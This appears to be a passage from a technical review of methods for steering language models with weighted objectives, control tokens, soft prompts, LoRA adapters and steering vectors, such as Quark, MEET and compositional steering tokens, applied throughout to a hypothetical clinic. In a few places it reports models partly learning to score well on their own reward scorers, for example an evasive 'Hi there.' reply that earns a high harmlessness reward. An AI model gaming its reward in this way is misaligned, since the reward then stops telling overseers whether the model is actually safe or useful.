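The same two replies can swap places when the weights change, which is how the model learns what the numbers mean.

The researchers tested small PaLM 2 models on two pairs of objectives: helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, and quality and factual accuracy in summaries. The second pair resembles the clinic's problem, because the accuracy scorer gave higher scores to concise summaries and the quality scorer to comprehensive ones. As the weights moved from one extreme to the other in 11 settings, the average rewards spread out evenly along the front. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an outside judge at two of these settings, also rated the method above its rivals. Gupta and colleagues caution, however, that the weights guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

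The results depended on which weights were used in training. In dialogue, a model trained mostly on extreme weights could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In summarization, a model trained mostly on balanced weights made nearly the same trade-off whatever the user asked for. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) focuses on this choice of weights. Its method, MAESTRO, writes the weights as a sentence, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and adds a written description of each objective.

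### Penalising a missed trade-off

A model can maximise the weighted reward and still not give users the mixture they wanted. He and colleagues show this with a simulated fisherman who can fish or gather wood. Each attempt has an even chance of success, so any plan brings in about 100 items. Suppose the user gives wood a weight of 0.6 and fish 0.4. Collecting only wood earns 60 points, while bringing back 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish earns 52. Training on the weighted sum therefore tends towards wood alone. Similarly, a patient who sets brevity to 0.6 might get replies as short as those for 1.0.

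Their method, Multi-Objective Control, also puts the weights before the message, but it adds a penalty to the weighted reward when the average rewards R̄ stray too far from the requested weights w:

penalty = max( MSE(R̄, w) − φ, 0 )

MSE is the mean squared difference, and φ, set to 0.1, is the error the method tolerates. The trainers first rescale the rewards to make them comparable with the weights. Because the penalty is based on the difference between the two, a weight is partly a target score, and a model can lose points for being more helpful than the weight specifies.

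The main tests used Llama 2 7B and weighed helpfulness against humour in one and against harmlessness in the other. The researchers measured control with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of weight settings in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Both tests gave a perfect 1.00 over 11 settings. A greater weight on humour always shifted the balance of rewards towards humour, though tau does not measure whether it shifted by the right amount.

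The penalty seems to be essential. On Qwen2.5-7B, tau was 0.96 with it and 0.56 without it. The model also kept the right order for weights it had not seen in training, but these all lay between the two extremes, which it had seen. Control was weaker with three objectives at once. Tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness.

### Weighting opposed prompts without training

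The simplest alternative is to write the weights into the prompt of an ordinary assistant. *MATO* (2026) compared this with trained methods. The prompted model generally scored higher overall, but its trade-offs were badly spread, perhaps because a single prompt does not convey the relative importance of each objective well.

Untrained models also change things the user did not mention. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measured texts on several scales, including reading level and length, and found such side effects even in strong models. Reinforcement learning improved control but did not eliminate the side effects. A clinic that asks for plainer words should check whether the model's replies have also grown longer.

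Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, leave the model untrained and apply the weights outside the prompt. They write two opposed prompts for each objective: an expert prompt zᵢ⁺ that encourages it and an adversarial prompt zᵢ⁻ that discourages it. For thoroughness, the clinic might use "Explain each step and anticipate further questions" and "Give only the bare minimum". At each step, the method computes the probability of every possible next token t under each prompt and combines the results:

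P(t) ∝ Σᵢ wᵢ · π(t | x, zᵢ⁺) / π(t | x, zᵢ⁻)

If "because" is three times as likely under the first prompt as under the second, thoroughness contributes three times its weight to that word. An absurd word can also have a high ratio if it is extremely unlikely under both prompts, so the method excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the expert prompt.

A model helps write the prompts. It generates responses to a sample of requests, and a reward model scores them. The first model then uses the best and worst responses as examples for generating still better and worse ones. After three rounds, another model compares the two sets and writes an expert prompt that would encourage the best responses and an adversarial prompt that would encourage the worst. The expert prompt for helpfulness has five points, such as offering examples and explaining unclear questions.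 These detailed prompts worked better than a single word such as "helpful", and removing the adversarial prompts also made the results worse.

In tests on Phi-2 and Llama-2-7b, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9 gradually increased the helpfulness reward and reduced harmlessness. The method can add a new objective with a new pair of prompts, whereas the trained methods would need more training. However, the model has to make a prediction under several prompts for every token, and the developer needs access to the token probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide in full.

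### What the numbers do not settle

As with written prompts, someone still has to name the objectives. For example, a model trained to balance only helpfulness and harmlessness has no setting for how plainly it writes.

Each objective also needs a scorer, and the control is only as good as these scorers. Even Fu and colleagues use them to build their prompts, although a person could write the prompts by hand. With harmlessness weighted at 0.9, their model answered "Hi there." when a user asked how to hurt someone with an ice pick, and it earned a high harmlessness reward. Their helpfulness scorer increasingly favoured long responses as the prompt search went on, which is one reason they stopped after three rounds. In an example from He and colleagues, with humour and helpfulness weighted equally, the model recommends enchantments and leather armour to a user who asks how to get close to a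 crocodile. Nearly all the results for trained weights come from reward models of this kind, often the same ones that guided the training.

Unusual combinations of weights are another weak point, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of one tenth, two objectives allow 11 combinations, three allow 66 and six allow 3,003. Training can cover all 11, but it will cover many of the 3,003 rarely or never. He and colleagues tested six objectives, but only in a simple fruit-collecting game.

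Weights are also wrong for requirements the clinic would never trade away. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.25 each to brevity, plain words, naming the guideline and referring emergencies. A reply that is perfect on the first three but fails to refer a patient having a heart attack scores 0.75, while one that refers the patient and scores 0.6 on each of the others gets 0.70. The clinic should keep the emergency rule out of the sum and reject any reply that breaks it, as it would when computing a joint pass rate.

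## Training tokens on preference data

To train control tokens, someone only has to score the replies. Training then ties each token to whatever replies with similar scores have in common, so, unlike with weights, nobody has to name the qualities that matter.

### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues, in *Quark* (2022), used such tokens to rid a language model of unwanted habits, such as insults and repetition. The method needs a starting model p₀, a set of prompts, and a reward function that can score any response. It works in rounds:

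1. The model writes a response to each prompt.
2. The reward function scores the responses, which join a growing pool.
3. A program sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into K groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each group has its own token, from r₁ for the lowest scores to r_K for the highest.
4. The model trains on responses from all the groups, with the group's token in front of each prompt.
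5. The next round begins, and the model now writes its responses with the top token in front of every prompt.

In step 4, training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the groups k and the responses y in each group:

log p(y | x, r_k) − β · Σ_t KL( p₀(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | x, y_<t, r_k) )

The first term is ordinary conditional training, and the second penalizes drift from the starting model. At each position t in the response, the penalty compares the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to every possible next token, given the text so far (y_<t). It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. After training, the developer puts r_K in front of every user's message.

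The tokens' meanings are relative: with five groups, the top token stands for the best fifth of the pool so far, so the quality it represents rises as better responses come in. Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell under every token from one round to the next. Within any round, it also fell steadily from the worst token to the best, so the tokens did control the output.

The main test used GPT-2 Large, five groups, and prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude a comment is, supplied the rewards. The trained model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts. At least one continuation was toxic for 3.5% of the prompts, compared with 52.0% for the original model and 4.4% for a model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. Quark also degraded the writing less than PPO did. Perplexity, which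 is higher when a text is less probable under a larger model, rose from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark and to 14.3 with PPO.

Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to score well on Perspective. Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with PPO, they judged each less toxic in 12% of comparisons, although the paper describes Quark as less toxic than all its rivals. Quark led PPO by 15% to 8% on creative-writing prompts.

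Lu and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time and tested the results on a separate set of prompts:

| Source of new responses | Groups used in training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model with the top token | All | 3.5% | 12.7 |
| Current model with the top token | Top group only | 1.4% | 21.9 |
| Current model with random tokens | All | 10.9% | 12.4 |
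| Original model | All | 18.3% | 12.5 |
| Current model, no tokens at all | Top group only | 14.6% | 14.2 |

Training on the top group alone reduced toxicity further but made the text much less fluent and varied, so the poor responses helped preserve the model's general ability to write. When all the responses came from the original model, with no fresh ones added during training, the toxic rate was five times as high. A clinic that trains only on its stored pairs of replies is closer to that case than to the full method.

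The clinic would also need a reward function, since its nurses chose between replies rather than scoring them. Lu and colleagues left it to future work to use human preferences, handle several rewards at once, and train fewer of the model's weights.

### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Quark corrects a model that has already learned unwanted behavior. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* instead put "good" and "bad" tokens into the training text from the beginning. In the toxicity experiment, a classifier scored every sentence in 3.32 billion tokens of text, and a 124-million-parameter model trained on all of it. The text this model wrote after the "good" token had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. As in Quark, the same scorer produced the labels and measured the result.

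Introducing the tokens only during fine-tuning worked much less well, even with 1.6 billion tokens of text. The researchers also tried to reduce leaks of personal information and violations of a style guide for Python code. They compared five ways of using the scores during pretraining, and only the tokens gave one of the best trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability in all three experiments. Removing the bad text enforced the style guide slightly better than the tokens did.

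In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 600 billion tokens of text. They scattered a single tag, meaning "potentially unsafe content", through harmful passages so that it filled 5% of the positions. The model learns to predict the tag as well as read it, so when the model writes, a search program can check how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate continuation and drop the half where it is most likely.

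The researchers then fine-tuned the model on school maths problems, which often weakens safety training. Afterwards it complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model trained with the tag only from instruction training onward. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of early tagging, because the model with the lower rate had apparently also pretrained on rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons. Those additions alone had reduced compliance from 38.8% to 20.0%, so the tag and the search program may account only for the further fall to 8%.

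In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the tag and the other safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. The search program worked best when the tag was present from the start. With ordinary sampling, which does not use the tag, the later starts often produced safer models. An early start therefore seems to matter most when the developer will use the tag to steer the finished model.

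Lu also co-led *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Quark that returned to labels written in ordinary words. It had a judge model rate each document and attached a label from "low" to "high". A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with labels on part of its data, averaged 48.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1% without labels. Labels on fine-tuning data, which developers had already selected for quality, added only 0.8 to 1.7 points. The clinic should probably also expect a small gain if its nurses were choosing between two fairly good drafts.

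Cui and colleagues also replaced the labels with critiques of one or two sentences. In a run that continued from a partly trained model, the critiques raised the average score across eight benchmarks from 53.1% to 55.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the score rose from 41.2% to 59.5%. The average gain on the other seven was only about 0.4 points, and the score on MATH, which has harder problems, fell from 51.6% to 46.5%. This is therefore weak evidence that a fuller description makes a better signal. The comparison did not include a learned token.

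### How MEET trains a signal

Quark trains one vector per signal together with the whole model. Xue and colleagues suspect that this teaches the signal poorly. MEET instead uses larger signals and trains them first, with the model frozen.

In one version of MEET, the signal is a soft prompt. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) sets out how such a prompt enters a model. A language model turns each token of a message into a vector v(x). A soft prompt of m vectors goes in front of these:

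[ e₁, …, e_m, v(x₁), …, v(x_L) ]

The model processes them all the same way. In MEET, e₁ to e_m all started as copies of the vector for "good" or "bad".

Xue and colleagues used GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its token vectors contain 2,048 numbers each, so two signals of 50 vectors contain

2 × 50 × 2,048 = 204,800 numbers

That is about 0.016% of the size of the model. With one vector per signal, the total is 4,096.

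The other version uses LoRA, which replaces a table of weights W inside the model with W + BA, where B and A are two thin, learned tables. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it has about 4.2 million entries, while an addition of rank 4 has 2 × 4 × 2,048 = 16,384. Seven such additions contain more numbers than a 50-vector prompt, and a model has many tables that can receive one.

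Both steps of MEET minimise the conditional training loss L given near the start. With θ for the model's own weights,

step 1: minimise L(θ, c_w, c_l) over c_w and c_l, with θ fixed

step 2: minimise L(θ, c_w, c_l) over θ, c_w and c_l

In step 1, the loss separates into two independent problems. The good signal c_w is trained only on the winning replies and the bad signal c_l only on the losing ones, so discarding the losing replies would not change c_w. Nothing in the loss pushes the two signals apart, so both will encode whatever the two sets of replies have in common, such as the general style of the data.

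Xue and colleagues recognise that step 1 wastes information in this way, which is one of their reasons for step 2. In step 2, both kinds of reply change the same model weights, so each can affect what the model does under the other's signal. At the clinic, step 1 would fit one signal to replies like the ambulance draft and another to replies like the symptom-diary draft, and only in step 2 would both kinds of draft train the same weights.

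### MEET against written prompts

The baseline was the same GPT-Neo model trained with written good and bad prompts, such as "A good conversation is". The paper calls this Chain of Hindsight, but the loss covers one reply at a time, and the paper does not mention putting several replies into one text, which seemed to be the more valuable part of the original method. The baseline is probably best understood as plain conditional training with written labels.

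A reward model compared the outputs on 5,132 conversations and 6,343 Reddit posts. A comparison counted as a tie when the model's preference for one output was between 45% and 55%. The table gives wins minus losses against the written prompts, in percentage points.

| Training method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| MEET, 1 vector | +0.94 | −77.85 |
| MEET, 20 vectors | +3.21 | +3.78 |
| MEET, 50 vectors | +3.53 | +5.65 |
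| MEET, 100 vectors | +1.67 | +6.77 |
| MEET, LoRA of rank 1 | +9.86 | +4.95 |
| MEET, LoRA of rank 4 | +13.11 | +7.00 |
| MEET, LoRA of rank 64 | +17.79 | +7.71 |
| DPO | +8.73 | −3.97 |

The −77.85 looks more like the result of a failed training run than evidence for Xue and colleagues' conclusion that a single vector is too small. That model's summaries had almost no overlap with the ones raters preferred (a ROUGE-L score of 5.69, against 25.03 for the baseline). But step 2 trains the entire model to write summaries, so it should have been able to write an ordinary one even if the signal carried no information. On dialogue, a signal of the same size did about as well as the written prompts.

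Excluding that run, the soft prompts have a small advantage. With this many test cases, sampling error can shift each figure by about 2 points in either direction, so the 50-vector prompt's lead is probably real for the models tested, but the differences between 20, 50 and 100 vectors on dialogue may well be noise. LoRA did much better on dialogue, and the gain grew with its rank.

The reward model was trained on the same preference data as MEET, which Xue and colleagues acknowledge makes it a less reliable judge. As a check, they had GPT-4 compare 128 outputs on each dataset, in both orders. The soft prompts led by 8.60 points on dialogue and 7.03 on summaries, and LoRA led by 22.66 and 10.15. The paper prints 13.00 for the last figure, which does not match its win and loss rates. With 128 examples, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the comparison clearly confirms only LoRA's lead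 on dialogue.

The paper gives the LoRA rank in the GPT-4 comparison as 4, but the reward model's dialogue figures printed beside GPT-4's (47.56% wins and 29.77% losses) are those for rank 64. GPT-4 may therefore have judged the rank-64 version instead.

A reply could also beat the baseline without being good. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make clam chowder. The LoRA model lists white beans, rice, corn and a quarter or half teaspoon each of several seasonings, including "paper". Its recipe has no clams, while the baseline's does.

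### What each step adds

Xue and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two steps, using 50 vectors or rank-4 LoRA. The figures are again wins minus losses against the written prompts, as scored by the reward model.

| Signal and dataset | Both steps | Step 1 only (model frozen) | Step 2 only (trained together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, dialogue | +3.53 | −5.77 | +0.27 |
| Soft prompt, summaries | +5.65 | −0.73 | −0.64 |
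| LoRA, dialogue | +13.11 | +2.38 | +2.46 |
| LoRA, summaries | +7.00 | +2.46 | −0.99 |

(The paper gives the LoRA gap on dialogue after step 1 as 2.83, apparently with two digits swapped.)

The last column compares words with learned signals most directly, because both methods train the signal and model in the usual way. The two perform about equally. Replacing "A good summary is" with 50 trainable vectors did not improve results by itself, so any advantage MEET has depends on training the signal first.

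LoRA with a frozen model did slightly better than a fully fine-tuned model with written prompts, although its lead is close to the margin of error. A clinic that did not want to alter its model, or could not afford to, might get most of the benefit of full fine-tuning by adding a small LoRA adapter.

Using both steps together worked best in all four cases, but it also took twice as much training. Each step made five passes through the data, so the full method made ten, while the baseline and the one-step versions made five. Xue and colleagues report that every model was at its best after the last pass, which suggests that some were still improving. Five more passes might have helped the written prompts too. Without a baseline trained for ten passes, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of learning the signal first from the benefit of more training.

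### MEET against DPO

DPO was the stronger opponent on dialogue and the weaker one on summaries. This table gives MEET's wins minus its losses against DPO:

| Signal and dataset | Reward model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, dialogue | −4.37 | +0.78 |
| LoRA, dialogue | +7.23 | +5.47 |
| Soft prompt, summaries | +9.31 | +17.97 |
| LoRA, summaries | +11.56 | +26.57 |

On dialogue, GPT-4's figures are too uncertain to rank the methods, since +0.78 is a lead of one example in 128. The reward model scored DPO above the soft prompt and LoRA above DPO. These outputs were generated at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, DPO matched LoRA on dialogue but fell further behind it on summaries.

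Besides giving long answers, the DPO model produced some broken outputs, even at a temperature of zero. One summary of a post about a student who copied part of an essay begins with the fragment "loe" and includes a detail that isn't in the post, that she has had a scholarship since the age of 11. A reply to a user who wants to be a news reporter begins with "oba!"

Faults like these suggest that the DPO training went badly. The paper gives one learning rate, 0.00002, for ordinary fine-tuning. If DPO used it too, its learning rate was 20 times the default in the original DPO paper. The paper also doesn't mention fine-tuning the model on good responses before DPO, which is normal practice, or give the value of β. The win on summaries is therefore weak evidence of how MEET would compare with a well-tuned DPO model.

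### What MEET did not test

MEET was tested with only one good and one bad signal, so both it and the baseline could be trained knowing only which reply won. The experiments therefore compare two ways of training a simple signal, and do not test the claim that learned signals handle complicated preferences better.

The clinic could measure this by collecting replies that vary in length, vocabulary, tone and use of guidelines, and recording which ones each nurse prefers. One team would write a prompt for each combination of preferences, and another would train signals from the nurses' choices alone. If Xue and colleagues are right, the written prompts should fall behind the trained signals as the number of preferences grows.

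The paper also does not report what the model writes under the bad signal. Every comparison uses the good signal, so the paper measures the quality of the replies but not how much the signals control them, which Quark's tests did measure. If both of MEET's signals produced similar replies, the win rates would not show it.

Xue and colleagues started their soft prompts from the words "good" and "bad" and tried no other starting values, though they note that soft prompts are sensitive to this choice. Good starting values may be easy to find for general approval but much harder to find for a preference that nobody has named, which is where learned signals would be most useful.

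The results also appear to come from one training run per setting. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) had already found that soft prompts, LoRA and similar methods are unstable, and that poor validation and testing practice had led to unreliable conclusions about them. MEET's collapsed run fits that warning. So does the choice of 50 vectors and rank 4 for the later comparisons, because the researchers picked these settings partly for their scores on the same examples they then used to report results.

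Finally, GPT-Neo 1.3B was small even in 2023, and Xue and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources for a larger model. Larger models made better use of written prompts in Chain of Hindsight's original tests. The same might happen here, which would reduce the advantage of learned signals.

### Later evidence for training the signal first

Nobody appears to have published a replication of MEET on a larger model, though later studies cite it, including *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024). *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) does something similar to MEET's first step by inserting one new layer into a model, freezing the original layers, and training the new layer on preference pairs. It uses the DPO loss, so the losing replies directly shape what the layer learns, whereas they cannot directly shape MEET's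 good signal.

The closest test of the order of training comes from reinforcement learning. Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, trained models to carry out tasks that require several calls to software tools. In the usual method, called GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at the same task and learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average:

A_j = (R_j − μ) / (σ + ε)

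R_j is the reward for attempt j, μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every A_j is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Zhong and colleagues put a "high reward" token before some attempts and a "low reward" token before others, so that the group would contain both successes and failures.

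The tokens can do this only if the model has learned what they mean. One version of each model was therefore first trained on successful and failed attempts with the matching tokens attached, and the other on good examples without tokens. The table shows how many test tasks each version completed after reinforcement learning.

| First stage | Qwen2.5-7B, no tokens in GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, tokens in GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B, no tokens in GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B, tokens in GRPO |
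|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples, no tokens | 48.75% | 46.25% | 35.00% | 35.00% |
| Good and bad examples with tokens | 73.75% | 85.00% | 46.25% | 48.75% |

Adding the tokens during reinforcement learning helped only the models that had already learned them. The scores differ by multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of about 80 tasks, so Llama gained two tasks and Qwen nine. The first stage made a larger difference, but it also exposed models to failed attempts that the other models had not seen, and these may have helped regardless of the tokens.

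This agrees with MEET's idea that a model should learn a signal before later training relies on it. It does not support the more specific claim that the model should be frozen while the signal is learned, because Zhong and colleagues trained the model in both stages.

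## Combining learned tokens for several preferences

MEET and RC-GRPO each trained a single pair of signals, but a clinic could easily need more. Suppose its patients can switch four options on or off: short replies, plain words, the name of the guideline, and Spanish. N options allow 2^N settings, so four allow 16 and ten allow 1,024. If every setting needed its own trained signal, the clinic would have no rated replies for most of them.

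Written prompts avoid this problem because anyone can join two sentences. "Reply in Spanish" and "Keep it short" work together even if nobody has trained the model on that pair. With learned signals, one could train a separate signal for each option and put several in the input at once, but the model would never have been trained on two of them together.

### How separately trained signals interfere

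Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, call this problem mutual interference. They estimate it by comparing two signals trained separately (φ̂₁ and φ̂₂) with the same two trained together (φ̃₁ and φ̃₂). If H is the output of one layer of the model for an input x, then

interference ≈ ‖ H(x, φ̂₁, φ̂₂) − H(x, φ̃₁, φ̃₂) ‖

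One experiment generated restaurant reviews using one signal for sentiment and another for the type of food. When the signals were learned vectors inserted at every layer, the sentiment signal alone produced the requested sentiment 84.8% of the time. Adding the food signal reduced this to 47.5%, about the same as guessing between positive and negative. Soft prompts, which enter only at the input, lost much less accuracy when combined, but they barely controlled sentiment even alone. With trained gates that limit each signal's strength, sentiment accuracy fell from 95.7% to 84.8% when the signals were combined.

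The order of the signals matters too. *Tailor* (2022) joined soft prompts for GPT-2 and found that the model attended more to the prompt closest to the text it was continuing.

Similar problems affect steering vectors, which a developer adds to the model's internal state while it processes text. *ORBIT* (2026) explains that when several are added together, a large vector can overwhelm a small one, opposed vectors can cancel, and similar ones can overshoot. In its tests, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" pointed partly in opposite directions, which would be a problem for a clinic that wants short replies citing guidelines. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown made vectors for 36 writing preferences in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026). Using two at once weakened the requested traits by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the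 method. With four, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested traits.

### One token for one long prompt

If the clinic's wishes never change, it doesn't need to combine signals. It can write them all into one prompt and compress that.

In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained a model to compress instructions itself. They placed a "gist" token after each instruction and blocked later tokens from attending to the instruction, so the model could use it only through the gist token. The trained model could then compress new instructions without further training. On unfamiliar instructions, ChatGPT preferred its replies to those of a model given the full instructions 49.7% of the time, nearly a tie. The figure fell to 45.8% on instructions written by people. These averaged only about 26 tokens, so the reported 26-fold compression is far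 below what replacing two pages would require.

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, compressed much longer prompts, but they had to train a separate token for each one. They call it a behaviour-equivalent token. The model stays frozen, and training minimises

(1 − λ) · L_recon + λ · L_KD, with λ = 0.9

The first term measures how well the model can write out the original prompt from the new token, helped by another token that means roughly "repeat the text above". The second term is self-distillation from the full prompt. For this, the clinic would need only 100 to 180 patients' questions and no rated replies.

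Across four models and two tasks, the token kept 98.9% of the full prompt's performance on average. This slightly overstates the token's effect, because some models did well with no prompt at all. When Llama 3.1 8B played fictional characters, it scored 69.3% with the full prompt, 66.2% with the token and 60.4% with neither, so the token recovered only about two thirds of the prompt's benefit. In six of the eight tests, however, the token recovered at least 96% of the benefit.

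The training target made a large difference. In the same role-play test, a single vector trained on reference answers scored 46.7% and one trained only to reproduce the prompt scored 21.4%, both lower than the score with no prompt.

A behaviour-equivalent token stands for a whole prompt, and individual rules can't be removed from it. A clinic with four on/off options would need 16 prompts and 16 tokens to cover every combination. Dong and colleagues did not test whether two such tokens work together.

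### A trained "and"

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train one token per behaviour and then another token used only to combine them. The language model stays frozen throughout.

In the first stage, the model predicts an answer y to a message x with a written instruction I_b, such as "Answer in German". It then predicts the same answer with a learned vector e_b in place of the instruction. Training adjusts the vector to minimise

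KL( P(y | x, I_b) ‖ P(y | x, e_b) )

The instruction varies among ten phrasings, so that the vector does not depend on one wording. In the second stage, the researchers freeze these vectors and train the "and" token on pairs of behaviours. The model now sees two written instructions in one case, and the sequence x, e_i, e_and, e_j in the other. Only e_and changes. A penalty is added to the loss:

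λ · Σ_b cos²( e_and, e_b )

The cosine is zero when two vectors are at right angles, so the penalty discourages the "and" token from turning into a copy of, say, the Spanish token.

The experiments used 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering language, number of words, number of sentences and capitalisation. Each behaviour had its own trained token, but the "and" token was trained on combinations of only 11 of them. The other four were German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. An "unseen" combination contains at least one of these four.

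This table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Each figure is a joint pass rate, averaged over every order of the signals.

| Signals | Two, seen | Two, unseen | Three, seen | Three, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
| Tokens with the trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
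| Trained "and" plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |
| Merged LoRAs | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |

Tokens placed side by side did worse than written instructions in every column, so interference is a real problem here too. The trained "and" removed most of it. On seen combinations the tokens only drew level with the instructions, but on unseen ones they led by about five points. (The instructions also did worse on unseen combinations, although they had no training on the others. The held-back behaviours are simply harder. Title case, for example, clashes with German's own rules for capitals.)

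The tokens outperformed the written instructions they were trained to imitate. Single tokens were barely ahead, at 92.0% against 91.7%, so most of the advantage came from combining them. One likely reason is that the "and" token was trained on many pairs, using answers written by a larger model, while nothing was trained to help the small model follow two written instructions at once. A fairer comparison would have used a soft prompt trained alongside the instructions on the same pairs.

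Using tokens and instructions together gave the best result on three behaviours. This amounts to asking for each behaviour twice, and repeating written rules also helped in the long-prompt tests described earlier. Radevski and colleagues did not try writing the instructions twice, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the tokens.

How much the penalty helps depends on how the "and" token is initialized. In tests on Qwen3-4B with unseen pairs, adding the penalty raised the score from 55.2% to 70.8% for a token that started as the ordinary word "and", but only from 66.9% to 69.1% for one that started at zero, the researchers' usual choice. In a separate test of penalty strengths, the score without any penalty was 67.6%, higher than at half or double the usual strength. The penalty may hardly matter for a token that starts at zero.

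### Order variance

Radevski and colleagues measure order variance as the gap between the best and worst order of the same signals. If a combination succeeds at rate a_i in order i, its order variance is

max |a_i − a_j| over all pairs of orders i and j

They average this over all combinations. Despite its name, the measure is a range and not a statistical variance.

For Qwen3-8B with two behaviours, order variance was 7.8 points for instructions and 5.3 for tokens with the trained "and". With three behaviours the ranking reversed, at 18.1 for instructions and 25.5 for tokens. Using both brought it down to 15.2. (A second comparison in the paper gives lower figures for the same model, but again the tokens were the most sensitive to order with three behaviours.)

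A developer can exploit this sensitivity by finding the best order. With the best order for each unseen set of three, the tokens reached 70.7%, compared with 63.9% for instructions and 70.3% for both together. But ten options allow 120 sets of three, each with six orders, so the search would need 720 tests, and the method was meant to avoid this growth in combinations.

### Other models and a fourth behaviour

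The tokens' lead over instructions did not carry over to every model. These are the joint pass rates on unseen sets of three:

| Model | Instructions | Tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 60.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| Llama3-3B | 33.8% | 33.9% | 43.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 40.2% | 39.5% | 52.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.5% | 35.5% | 37.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 30.9% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
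| Gemma3-4B | 21.1% | 18.8% | 26.7% |

On Llama3-8B, the tokens also did slightly worse than instructions with two behaviours, at 67.0% against 67.8%. Token order seems to be part of the reason, because in the best order the tokens beat instructions on sets of three, by 54.1% to 48.2%. Using tokens and instructions together beat instructions alone on all seven models, and Llama3-8B gained the most. The evidence for combining the two is stronger than the evidence that tokens can replace instructions.

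The researchers then added a fourth behaviour, wrapping the answer in JSON (a standard data format), and tested the larger Qwen3-14B. With three behaviours, the tokens scored 76.3% and the instructions 70.6%. With four, the tokens scored 53.5%, the instructions 64.4%, and both together 67.5%. Order variance with four behaviours was 60.0 points for tokens, 19.5 for instructions and 25.5 for both. Four signals have 24 possible orders, which makes an extreme result more likely, but that applies to the instructions too.

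Radevski and colleagues describe the decline as contained and see it as evidence that "and" has learned a general operation. The token still works in a setting it was never trained on, but a loss of 23 points from one added behaviour suggests that it would not work with many more. Training on larger sets may not solve this. When they also trained "and" on sets of three, Qwen3-14B scored 63.9% on unseen sets of three, compared with 68.0% without that training.

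### Training the signals together

The alternative is to train the signals together. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) does this for steering vectors, using a small trained gate to set the strength of each vector according to the model's current state. Averaged over nine models and 126 language-behaviour pairs, gates trained together scored 82.5, compared with 72.4 for written prompts and 64.8 for gates trained separately. But the researchers trained new gates for every pair and for each of 108 sets of three, so the amount of training still grows with the number of combinations.

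In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) limit this work by training on a sample of combinations. They study refusals that depend on the user. For example, a service might want to discuss alcohol with adults but not with children. They chose five categories (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex) and collected 500 requests for each that widely used models normally answer, plus 500 unrelated requests. Each category has a few learned tokens, and the model stays frozen. The service puts the tokens for the active categories in front of the user's message.

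With K categories, there are 2^K − 1 ways to have at least one active, which makes 31 for five categories. MOSAIC groups these by the number of active categories, r, and gives each group a fixed number of training examples, N_r. Each combination in a group then gets

N_r / C(K, r)

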